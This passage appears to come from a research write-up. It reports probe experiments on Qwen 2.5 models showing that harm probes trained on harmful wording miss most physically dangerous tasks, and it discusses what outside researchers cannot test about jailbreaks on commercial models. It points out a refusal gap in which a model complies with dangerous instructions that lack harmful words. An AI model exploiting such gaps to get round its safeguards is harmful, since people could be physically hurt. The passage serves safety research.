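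The study used 300 safe household tasks, 113 tasks with harmful wording and 187 that were dangerous only as physical actions. In four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, a probe trained on harmful wording detected 87% to 91% of new tasks with such wording, but only 20% to 33% of the physically dangerous ones. A probe trained on physical danger transferred better, detecting 68% to 85% of the tasks with harmful wording.

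The two probes also pointed in different directions, about 76° apart in the smallest model. Probes trained on random halves of the same data can differ a lot too, so the researchers split the dangerous tasks at random 200 times into groups of the same sizes. The angle between the resulting probes averaged 60° and never reached 76°.

Part of the remaining difference may come from wording. The researchers sorted the dangerous tasks using 25 keywords, so the groups differ in vocabulary by design. The probe for harmful wording also flagged none of the safe tasks, which suggests that its threshold was strict. A lower threshold might have caught more of the physical dangers.

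A second dataset controls for wording better. Its labels depend on the combination of an object and a place, so neither is dangerous by itself. A classifier that counts words did no better than chance on randomly held-out examples. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.718 on combinations left out of its training, compared with 0.398 for a control with arbitrary labels. The model therefore represents some information about physical danger, although the probe recovers it imperfectly.

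The study didn't measure refusals or steer the model, so it can't show whether the model uses this information. But it gives a reason to be cautious about harm directions from the usual collections, since a low score on such a direction may mean only that the request lacks harmful words. If safety training linked refusal mainly to wording, a model might also comply with a physically dangerous instruction without any jailbreak.

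### What outsiders cannot test

Outside researchers can usually send prompts to leading commercial models and read the answers, but can't record or change the models' activations. They can measure how often a jailbreak works, whether it also works on an open model, and how its success varies with wording or language.

Researchers without access to a model's internals can't find out which internal signals a jailbreak changed, or restore one of them to see whether the refusal returns. They may not even know whether the model itself produced a refusal, since a company may run a separate filter on the model's input or output.

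The fact that an attack transfers from an open model to a commercial one is weak evidence that it works the same way in both. Developers of commercial models could check by running the open-model experiments on their own models, and could publish the results without releasing the weights.
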